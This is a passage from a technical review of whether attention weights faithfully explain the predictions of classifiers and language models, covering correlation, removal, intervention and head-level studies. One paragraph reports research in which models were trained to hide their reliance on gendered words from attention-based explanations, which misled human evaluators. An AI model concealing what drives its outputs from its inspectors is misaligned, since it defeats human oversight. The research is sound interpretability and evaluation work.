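| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
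| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A value of 0.37 means the two rankings ordered a little over two thirds of word pairs the same way, when chance would give half. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its weights agreed much better with the gradients. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the LSTM's weights are misleading because each applies to a vector that mixes information from many words, while a heat map shows it as a weight on a single word.

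On nearly every task, gradients and leaving out words agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention. This makes it less likely that the low agreement with attention comes from errors in those two measures, though Jain and Wallace don't treat them as the truth. A better objection is that unimportant words lower $\tau$, because their order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might agree well with the other measures on the top $k$ words alone. A top-k count uses only those words, so these correlations are weaker evidence against using such counts than they first appear.

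Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens were most relevant to a prediction, and that input saliency methods are better suited to this. These methods, which include computing gradients and leaving out words, score the input tokens themselves. Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason to use attention instead just because it provides one weight per token.

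This argument holds even if attention weights are useful, as long as someone who wants to know about the input has a more direct way to find out. It doesn't apply to researchers who want to know how a particular head moves information, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular saliency method is faithful.

### Removing what the model attends to most

A more direct test is to remove the most attended parts and see whether the prediction changes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They left the vectors entering the layer unchanged, so the test shows whether the weights correctly rank those vectors, not the original words. Serrano and Smith consider ranking the vectors correctly the lowest standard that attention should meet.

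Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers. In the main design, a recurrent network combined words into sentence representations, and the final attention layer then distributed its weight over the sentences, usually ten or fewer. They compared removing the most attended sentence with removing a random one. Depending on the dataset, only removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in 7.6 to 12.2 percent of texts, while neither removal changed it in 84.2 to 89.6 percent.

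Attention weights were therefore informative, but the sentence with the highest weight was usually unnecessary. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because texts repeat information. A question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it. Emotional messages are probably similar. If someone writes that they are scared, couldn't sleep and keep crying, a model could recognize distress without the word "scared".

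Redundancy in the input is a problem for all lists of important words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. This assumption fails when the input contains two sentences that are each enough for the decision.

Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should put the items that matter at the top, so few removals are needed. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on how sensitive the decision was to each weight, and an order based on that sensitivity multiplied by the weight.

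The attention order often beat the random order but did worse than the sensitivity order. In ten of the 16 tested models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the sensitivity order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. When the layer attended to individual words, the decision often changed only after a large share of them, sometimes out of hundreds, had been removed. In those cases, a list of the five or ten most attended words would have left out most of what supported the decision.

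As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention did better in models that didn't combine the words before the attention layer. In those models, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by sensitivity, or better. Serrano and Smith also warn that their test would be too crude for models that write text, because almost any change might alter the next word.

### Whether different weights should give different outputs

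To test their second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. The change was often small, even when the model had given one word a very high weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for classification.

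One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative movie review in which the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative ones highlight "was". The model gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive with either set of weights. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting "waste" is misleading.

Jain and Wallace also found an exception. When a model had concluded that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights usually changed the prediction a lot. They think this is because a few words in a discharge summary are almost certain signs of diabetes, so the model has to attend to them. Where the evidence is spread throughout a text, as it tends to be in movie reviews, the model doesn't need any particular word.

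Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlations convincing but raise two objections to the experiments with alternative weights. The first is that a model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights imposed separately on each text don't come from any trained model. The second is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model combines their weighted vectors into a single score, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights produced that score.

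The second objection holds if an explanation only has to be plausible. If it has to identify a cause, Jain and Wallace's result still counts, because it shows that the model didn't need to attend to "waste" to reach that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation, because alternatives exist.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposes several tests, using the same kind of LSTM as the earlier paper "Attention is not Explanation". One test fixes all attention weights to be equal and trains the model that way. If the model does as well without learned attention, the learned weights can hardly explain its success. Another test trains a second model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This answers Wiegreffe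 and Pinter's first objection to the earlier paper, since the alternative weights now come from a trained model.

A further test transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights help this network, they must contain some information about which words matter for the task. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's positive classifications that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

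| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained to have different weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
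| Word-by-word network, weights from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the altered LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Learned attention helped little on SST, where replacing its weights with equal ones lowered the score by less than one hundredth of a point. It made even less difference on a news task and a newsgroup task. Wiegreffe and Pinter remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped those two tasks.

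Models with very different attention weights could still predict well. On Diabetes, the altered model in the table did worse than the original, but a version with somewhat less extreme weights performed exactly as well as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though less so than Jain and Wallace's separate search on each text suggested. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. The models' attention weights were similar on SST but varied considerably for patients without diabetes, so some of the variation that Jain and Wallace found occurs without manipulation.

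The transferred weights are the best evidence in favor of attention. The simple network performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, while the altered LSTM's weights greatly hurt its performance on SST and IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the prediction.

But even if the weights pick out informative words, the LSTM may not have relied on them for a particular prediction. In the same test, the altered LSTM scored 0.905 on IMDb even though its weights were nearly useless as a guide to individual words. The LSTM must have received the relevant information at other positions, presumably because the recurrent network had already moved it there.

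*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that models, including BERT, can be trained to give very little attention to certain words, such as gendered pronouns, while still relying on them. In some models, the information had moved to neighboring positions. In others, the vectors of the low-attention words had become longer, which made up for the low weights.

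They then showed three students short biographies with the most attended words highlighted and asked whether gender had influenced the model's guess at the person's occupation. With ordinary weights, the students thought gender had influenced most of the guesses. With the manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, although the model still used gender. Three people is a very small sample, but the finding that weights can hide what a model uses doesn't depend on their answers. The result means that low attention to emotion words isn't enough to conclude that emotion played no role, but it doesn't show that ordinary weights are misleading, because most models aren't trained to hide anything.

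How easily the weights can be manipulated depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it didn't produce different weights on those tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that attention was harder to alter in models that also learned to fill in hidden words. On a newsgroup task, making the weights equal lowered such a model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but the ordinary model's by only 10. On news articles, the extra training made little difference.

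Because the results vary this much, asking whether attention is faithful in general makes little sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies what a model does, so critics will always find a counterexample to the claim that a method is faithful. They propose asking how faithful the method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For example, attention did fairly well when a model detected diabetes but poorly for many movie reviews.

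### When different weights give exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights and accept small changes in the prediction. Brunner and colleagues pointed out that in a transformer, once the text is long enough, there are always alternative weights that leave a head's output exactly the same.

Take one query position that can attend to $n$ tokens. Write its weights as a row $a$, and let $T$ be a table with one row per token, holding the token's transformed value vector. The head's output is $aT$. The original value vectors have only $d_v$ entries, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be independent of one another. If $n$ is greater than $d_v$, some combination of rows must therefore cancel out. In other words, there is a row of numbers $x$, not all zero, for which $xT=0$, and

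$$(a+\varepsilon x)T=aT+\varepsilon\,xT=aT$$

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of $x$ must sum to zero. With this added condition, such an $x$ is certain to exist when $n$ is greater than $d_v+1$. The original weights are all positive, so the new ones are too if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Researchers call the weights non-identifiable because the output doesn't determine them.

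Suppose each value vector is a single number, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. With weights of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the attention output is 0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1. With weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, it is 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2, which is also 1. The middle token has the highest weight in the first case and the lowest in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same vector.

Value vectors have 64 entries in BERT-base and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a Llama head has this freedom whenever it attends to at least 130 tokens. A short chat with system instructions can easily be that long.

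This doesn't make the weights arbitrary. The head computes one set of weights from its queries and keys, and it may not be able to produce many of the alternatives. The weight of 0.60 on the middle token still correctly describes the head's routing. But it doesn't follow that the output would have been different if the head had attended to something else, because some changes to the weights would have left the output the same.

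Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to defend this causal claim. They consider an explanation faithful only if the prediction would have been different without the factor it names. Raw attention weights can't meet this standard when several sets of weights give the same output, so they remove the part of the weights that has no effect and call the rest efficient attention. They do this by projecting the weights onto the space perpendicular to every $x$ that satisfies $xT=0$ and whose entries sum to zero.

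In the example, the only such directions are (1, −2, 1) and its multiples. Removing that component from either set of weights leaves a weight of one third on each token. For given value vectors, all sets of weights that produce the same head output have the same efficient attention, so the output determines efficient attention uniquely, unlike raw attention.

Naim and Asher tested this with Wiegreffe and Pinter's models. When they replaced the attention weights with efficient ones, the predictions typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.03. When they used the efficient version of one minus each weight, the predictions changed much more. But this second replacement alters the weights so drastically that it reveals little about what happens when attention moves from one word to another.

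Efficient attention can also produce negative weights, although Naim and Asher claim that it can't. They criticize a similar, earlier projection by Brunner and colleagues because it can produce such weights, which are hard to interpret as shares of attention. If the three tokens have weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, efficient attention gives them about 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. These numbers sum to 1 and give the same output as the original weights.

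Even without negative values, efficient attention is unique only with respect to the head's output. Different head outputs can lead to the same prediction, especially in a model that reduces everything to one score. Naim and Asher also report that efficient weights tend to be close to uniform, though the highest raw weights usually remain the highest. If so, a list of the most attended tokens ranks them by small differences in weight once the ineffective part is removed.

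### A transformer that can attend equally to everything

An attention pattern may also reveal nothing about a task that the model performs perfectly. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove this for bounded Dyck languages, which consist of properly nested brackets of several types with a limit on nesting depth. For example, "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" isn't. A person would find the right closing bracket by looking for the most recent unclosed bracket. It seems natural to expect a model to attend to that bracket too, and earlier researchers had reported such attention patterns.

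Wen and colleagues show that a transformer can use a different method. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. For such a model to predict optimally in strings of any length, the second layer must let the brackets of each completed pair cancel each other out:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,u_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,u_{\text{close}}=0$$

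Here $s$ is a bracket's attention score before softmax, and $u$ is its value vector after the mean-subtraction step of the normalization. This is called the balance condition. It makes sense because a completed pair doesn't affect which closing bracket comes next.

In the string "[()", the two round brackets can cancel even if their scores are equal, as long as their vectors are exact opposites. This leaves the square bracket, from which the rest of the model can compute that the only possible closing bracket is "]". A transformer can therefore solve the task with uniform attention, which gives every bracket the same weight. Wen and colleagues trained models with uniform attention and got over 99 percent accuracy. In such a model, the round brackets together get twice the weight of the square one, although only the square one affects the answer.

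They also trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, that learned their attention in the usual way from strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but most didn't attend mainly to the last unmatched bracket, and their attention patterns depended heavily on the random starting point. Over 40 starting points, the average squared difference between the patterns on one test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. If attention patterns revealed how these models solve the task, nearly every model would be solving it differently.

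The variation was smaller when the models were more constrained. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. Models they trained to satisfy the balance condition more closely also did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. So a property that helps models generalize may be impossible to see in the attention weights alone, because it also depends on the value vectors.

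Wen and colleagues' proof concerns brackets, which are much simpler than language, and it shows only that attention can be uninformative. Some models may still have attention patterns that people can interpret. But the proof refutes the idea that a model must attend most to whatever determines its answer.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The experiments by Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Naim and Asher use recurrent networks or simpler models, although Naim and Asher's theory is about transformers. Only Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with BERT and Wen and colleagues' work on brackets involve transformers. Most of the famous dispute is therefore about designs that hardly anyone uses for language models today. The non-identifiability result, however, applies to any transformer head that attends to enough tokens.

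In these experiments, attention was a worse guide when the model had mixed information between words before the attention layer. This lesson probably still applies to the final layers of a transformer, which come after many rounds of such mixing. In Abnar and Zuidema's test of DistilBERT on movie reviews, final-layer attention agreed very little with gradients.

The evidence in favor of attention is harder to apply to transformers. The recurrent models made their predictions from a vector produced by one attention layer, so a high weight had a good chance of affecting the result. In a transformer, the last layer's attention only adds to the residual stream, and each head supplies only part of that addition. Serrano and Smith found that the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, but this may well not hold for weights averaged over the heads in a transformer's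 last layer.

Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights might find fewer in a language model than in a two-label classifier, at least in texts too short for exact non-identifiability. The classifier produces a single probability, which many different sets of weights can reproduce. A language model produces probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens or more, so alternative weights that change the head's output should be less likely to leave them all the same.

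## What interventions on language models have found

The 2019 dispute about attention mostly concerned classifiers, but researchers have since run similar tests on models that generate text. Some tests change the attention weights to see whether the output changes. Others check whether the model still performs well with only the tokens that received the most attention.

### Raising attention to chosen tokens

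If attention weights measure influence, raising them should change the output. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried this with articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. They suspected that these tokens help a model carry information through a clause, so they added a bias to the attention scores before softmax:

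$$A'_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B_j\right)$$

The bias $B_j$ equals a fixed number $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function token, and 0 otherwise. They applied it in every head of every layer, with values of $\delta$ up to 2.

A bias of 2 multiplies a function token's weight by about 7.4 relative to other tokens. A head that gave function tokens 20 percent of its attention would then give them 65 percent. The average change was much smaller. At a distance of five tokens, mean attention to function tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

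| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 points at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence for this is thin. They used only two seeds, and for that reason call the result for LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary. They confirmed that the bias moved attention at a distance of five tokens, but did not confirm this at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of benefit matters most and an attention sink could have absorbed the bias. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the fall in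 attention with distance but also use to mean worse predictions, so it is hard to tell how much the bias changed what the models predicted.

Dangal and Shakya's second argument comes from a memory test. Each prompt contained four facts with invented names, separated by filler text, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 percent. They take this as evidence against attention because attention falls more steeply with distance in LLaMA. But LLaMA also did worse, which is what we would expect if attention mattered. A better argument is that both models improved as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though attention fell. However, greater distances also put more space between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

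In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a similar bias had a clear effect when applied to tokens that contained a possible answer. They hid three contradictory sentences in a long text. The first gave a password as "Yin", the second as "Vin" and the third as "Kin". Models tended to answer "Yin". As the researchers raised the bias on the second sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to about 40 percent and overtook that of "Yin".

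The researchers also collected 50 math problems that a model had answered incorrectly, apparently because it overlooked a word. In one, 20 percent of a dance class took contemporary dance and 25 percent of the remaining students took jazz, but the model calculated 25 percent of the whole class. A bias on "remaining" corrected the answer. Biasing the overlooked word corrected 45 of the 50 answers. This is a large effect, although the researchers chose the problems and words by hand, and a bias on some other word might also have fixed some of the answers.

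These results are compatible with Dangal and Shakya's if extra attention matters only when the attended vector contains something the output depends on, such as a password the question asks for. The average comma probably contains nothing like that. Neither study limited the bias to the final layers, so the effect of attention there could be weaker.

### Comparing attended tokens with random ones

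Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested lists of attended tokens more directly. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20 percent of tokens with the highest weights, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's prediction survived:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{no text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{no text})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, and NSR stands for normalized score retention. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive. The score is 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" and 0.50 with no text, so the two words preserve 0.22 of the full phrase's 0.28 gain over no text, or 79 percent.

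Two random words might preserve as much of the prediction as the attended tokens, "gorgeous" and "seductive," so Basu and Chakraborty repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the prediction than the attended tokens do. If that is true of 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92 percent. Tokens chosen at random would have a win rate of about 50 percent.

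They tested seven models on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. In a second version, they replaced the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them, after filtering out words that would reveal the label. The table shows attention's win rates in percent, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | Short reviews (SST-2) | Long reviews (IMDb) | Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
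|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
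| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention usually beat chance, and for Qwen on long reviews it beat nearly every random set. Its advantage was small on short reviews, which are closest in length to an emotional message. Win rates on short reviews ranged from 45.5 to 59.6 percent with replacement.

Basu and Chakraborty used deletion to test both attention and gradients, and they emphasize that 18 of the 56 English results were worse than random. Of those 18, 14 came from gradients. The four from attention had win rates between 44.0 and 49.4 percent, which is close to chance. When Llama 3.1-8B classified a text containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradients marked "a" as important but not the adjectives. If gradients are often this poor, a low correlation between attention and gradients is weaker evidence against attention than it might seem.

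The win rates are also unstable. Attention's win rate in GPT-2 ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 percent across five wordings of the instruction for classifying short reviews. On French reviews, GPT-2's result was 15.8 percent in the paper's main comparison but 49.0 percent in a check that kept the same share of tokens. A single win rate is therefore weak evidence, even about the model and task it was measured on.

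Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the attended tokens overlapped with the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer on e-SNLI. In GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04. The study used about 350 to 490 texts per model, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 but not a much smaller one. At least on this task, a list of attended tokens that made sense to people was no more likely to be faithful than one that didn't.

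The study averaged attention over all layers, so its results don't show how the final layers would do on their own. The average includes early layers, where each position still mostly represents its own word, and this may give attention an advantage that a list from the final layers wouldn't have.

### Whether deletion is a fair test

One objection to such tests is that deleting words creates unnatural text. Phrases like "gorgeous seductive" are rare in training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because words are missing. A researcher could then wrongly treat the change as evidence about the explanation.

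Comparing the tokens with random sets of the same size partly answers the objection that fragments are unnatural, because the random fragments are unnatural too. Basu and Chakraborty found that this comparison often changes the conclusion when steps are removed from models' written reasoning. Their method disagreed with ERASER, an older benchmark without a random comparison, in 44 percent of 120 tests of whether removing the important steps changed the answer. In 92 percent of the disagreements, the ERASER result was more favorable, usually because removing random steps did about as much damage as removing the important ones.

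The random comparison doesn't fully solve the problem, because some fragments are stranger than others and a method could beat it by keeping tokens that make the text look more normal. Replacing tokens avoids shortening the text, but it can also produce unnatural phrases, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", and the new words may push the model toward another answer.

Deletion and replacement can lead to opposite conclusions. For Llama 3.2-3B on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. On long reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate in four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80 percent of a long review leaves very broken text. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 55 percent as the minimum for positive evidence, and switching methods moved 5 of the 28 attention results across that threshold. They recommend reporting both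 win rates and treating the gap as uncertainty. For Qwen on e-SNLI, the two win rates were almost identical at 77.3 and 77.5 percent, so it is less likely that either kind of unnatural text produced the result.

Another option is to fine-tune the model on altered texts so that they no longer differ from its training data. But as Basu and Chakraborty point out, the test then applies to the fine-tuned model, not the one people use.

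A test can also favor methods that resemble it. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) compared several methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. One method replaced each sentence of the prompt with end-of-text markers and measured how much the probability of the reply fell. Another summed attention weights over all heads and layers, then multiplied the sums by scores from integrated gradients.

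Their main test again replaced sentences with end-of-text markers, in the order each method ranked them. A lower score meant a better ranking. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions, the replacement method scored 0.341 and the attention-based method 0.470. They also checked whether each method gave the relevant sentences roughly equal credit on math problems with irrelevant sentences added. On this test, the attention-based method did better than the replacement method in three of four models. Attention may not be the reason, since integrated gradients alone did even better in all four.

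### Heads whose attention matches their function

Results are more favorable to attention as an explanation when researchers study individual heads and intervene to confirm what each one does. Induction heads are the best-known example. If "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", the token that followed the first "Aunt", and helps the model repeat it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identified these heads by how much attention they gave to the expected token in random text.

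*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for this measure. It repeats a sequence of $N=1{,}000$ tokens and calculates

$$\text{induction score}=\frac{\sum_{j=2}^{N}A_{N+j-1,\,j}}{N-1}$$

Here $j$ is a position in the first copy, and $N+j-1$ is the position in the second copy where the token just before $j$ appears again. The score is the average attention that the head gives from $N+j-1$ to $j$. A head that always gave its full attention to $j$ from that position would score 1.

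*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in all eight small models it examined, whereas a random head would score about 0.011. It then measured how much copying ability each model lost when the top head was switched off, and compared this with the effect of switching off 24 random heads. The result supported a causal role for induction heads, but copying didn't depend on attention alone. In Pythia-70M, switching off the top head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while switching off the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Models with higher induction scores also didn't clearly copy better. The correlation was 0.57, which isn't statistically significant with eight models.

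A good control also accounts for the layer. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) disabled the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest scores by replacing their outputs with averages. As a control, it disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers, so that the importance of those layers alone couldn't explain a difference. The paper still calls the attention score a proxy, because confirming that a head is an induction head requires showing how it works inside the model.

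Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy information from a long text into the answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) tested them in a version of LLaMA 2 7B trained on long texts by asking it to find one short sentence in a long document. When the researchers disabled the top retrieval heads, the model did much worse and made up answers. Disabling other heads at random made no difference.

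The contrast was weaker in *DeCoRe* (2024), which disabled increasing numbers of heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct while it summarized news. The correlation between the number of disabled heads and factual accuracy was −0.93 for retrieval heads and −0.94 for random ones. These correlations are similar because both declines were steady, but accuracy fell sharply when retrieval heads were disabled and only gradually, with much more variation, when random heads were.

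*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) disabled a model's retrieval heads, collected the answers it gave without them, and trained the original model to prefer its normal answers. The training improved performance on long texts in four models from three families.

This evidence is stronger than a list of attended tokens because researchers link a head's attention to a rule and then test whether the model relies on the head. The weight on "Sally" shows where a head attended once. A high induction score shows that, when a token repeats, the head attends to the token that followed it earlier, even in meaningless text. Disabling the head then shows whether copying depends on it.

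### Learning which heads to rely on

If some heads are informative and others aren't, a method could learn how much to rely on each. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did this with a method called AT2. It scores a source $s$, such as a word or sentence in the prompt, by

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the average attention from the reply's tokens to $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and the coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ determines how much that head counts. The usual average over heads is the special case where all the coefficients are equal.

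To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid random halves of the sources from the model by blocking all attention to them, and measured how the probability of its original reply changed. Blocking attention leaves the text intact but may produce internal vectors unlike those in normal use. The researchers then chose the coefficients that best predicted the changes in probability. With 2,000 examples and 32 random halves for each, this takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of a single run.

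A question about a football player's shortest field goal illustrates the differences between heads. One head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances the model mentioned in its reply. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words, so in this example the head in the latest layer wasn't the most informative.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of questions and news summaries, with 400 examples from each. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the original reply became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of hiding random sets of sources. AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra model runs for every new reply. Averaged attention did especially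 poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, even though AT2 worked well using the same attention weights.

This is probably the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about which words influenced a reply. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself, so mostly the same heads seem to be useful across tasks. Using AT2's scores to remove passages the model didn't need also improved its answers to questions that required combining two passages.

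But the attention weights alone aren't enough to determine which heads to rely on. AT2 learns this from interventions during training, and its evaluation uses the same kind of intervention. Applying it to another model requires learning new coefficients. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for regions of an image, with one feature for each head, but learns only from examples the model answered correctly. Its scores may therefore be less reliable when the model makes a mistake, which is often when people most want an explanation.

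### Long prompts and irrelevant tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested AT2 and other methods on prompts in which they knew where the answer was. They put the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' into a long unrelated text and asked for the password. A good method should assign most of its credit to the secret sentence, the question and the general instructions at the beginning. The table shows the percentage of total credit these parts received, by prompt length in tokens.

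| Method | LLaMA2-7B, 1,000 | LLaMA2-7B, 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 | Mistral-7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every token | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Size of the gradient | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| AtMan (weakens attention to tokens) | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| Attention bias optimization | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

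The last method, Zhang and colleagues' own, searches for the bias on each token that makes the model's answer most likely, while keeping the biases small, and scores each token by the size of its bias. Even this method assigned over half its credit to irrelevant text. In a heat map of AT2's scores, much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

Zhang and colleagues describe the decline in long prompts as a collapse. Part of the decline occurs because a longer prompt divides the credit among more irrelevant tokens. With Mistral-7B, AT2 gave the relevant parts 2.8 times the credit they would get from an equal split when the prompt had 1,000 tokens, and 7.8 times when it had 10,000. By this measure, AT2 distinguished relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer prompt, even though the small amounts it gave to thousands of irrelevant tokens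 added up to over 94 percent of the total.

This difference matters for lists of top tokens, which depend on the ranking and not on the total. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 90 percent of tokens from a long text, then asked Qwen3-14B questions about it. The model answered 56.0 percent correctly with AT2's ranking, 41.0 percent with the gradient's, and 3.6 percent when every token had the same score. A method can assign most of its credit to the wrong tokens and still be fairly good at finding the ones a model needs.

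The test also assumes that the unrelated text doesn't influence the answer. The text's meaning seems unlikely to matter, but a model might store information about the prompt at a comma or full stop in that text, or use the punctuation as an attention sink. Some of the credit that looks misplaced could then be correct. Replacing the unrelated text and measuring the probability of "Yin" again would show how much the answer depends on it.

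### Tracing influence with attribution graphs

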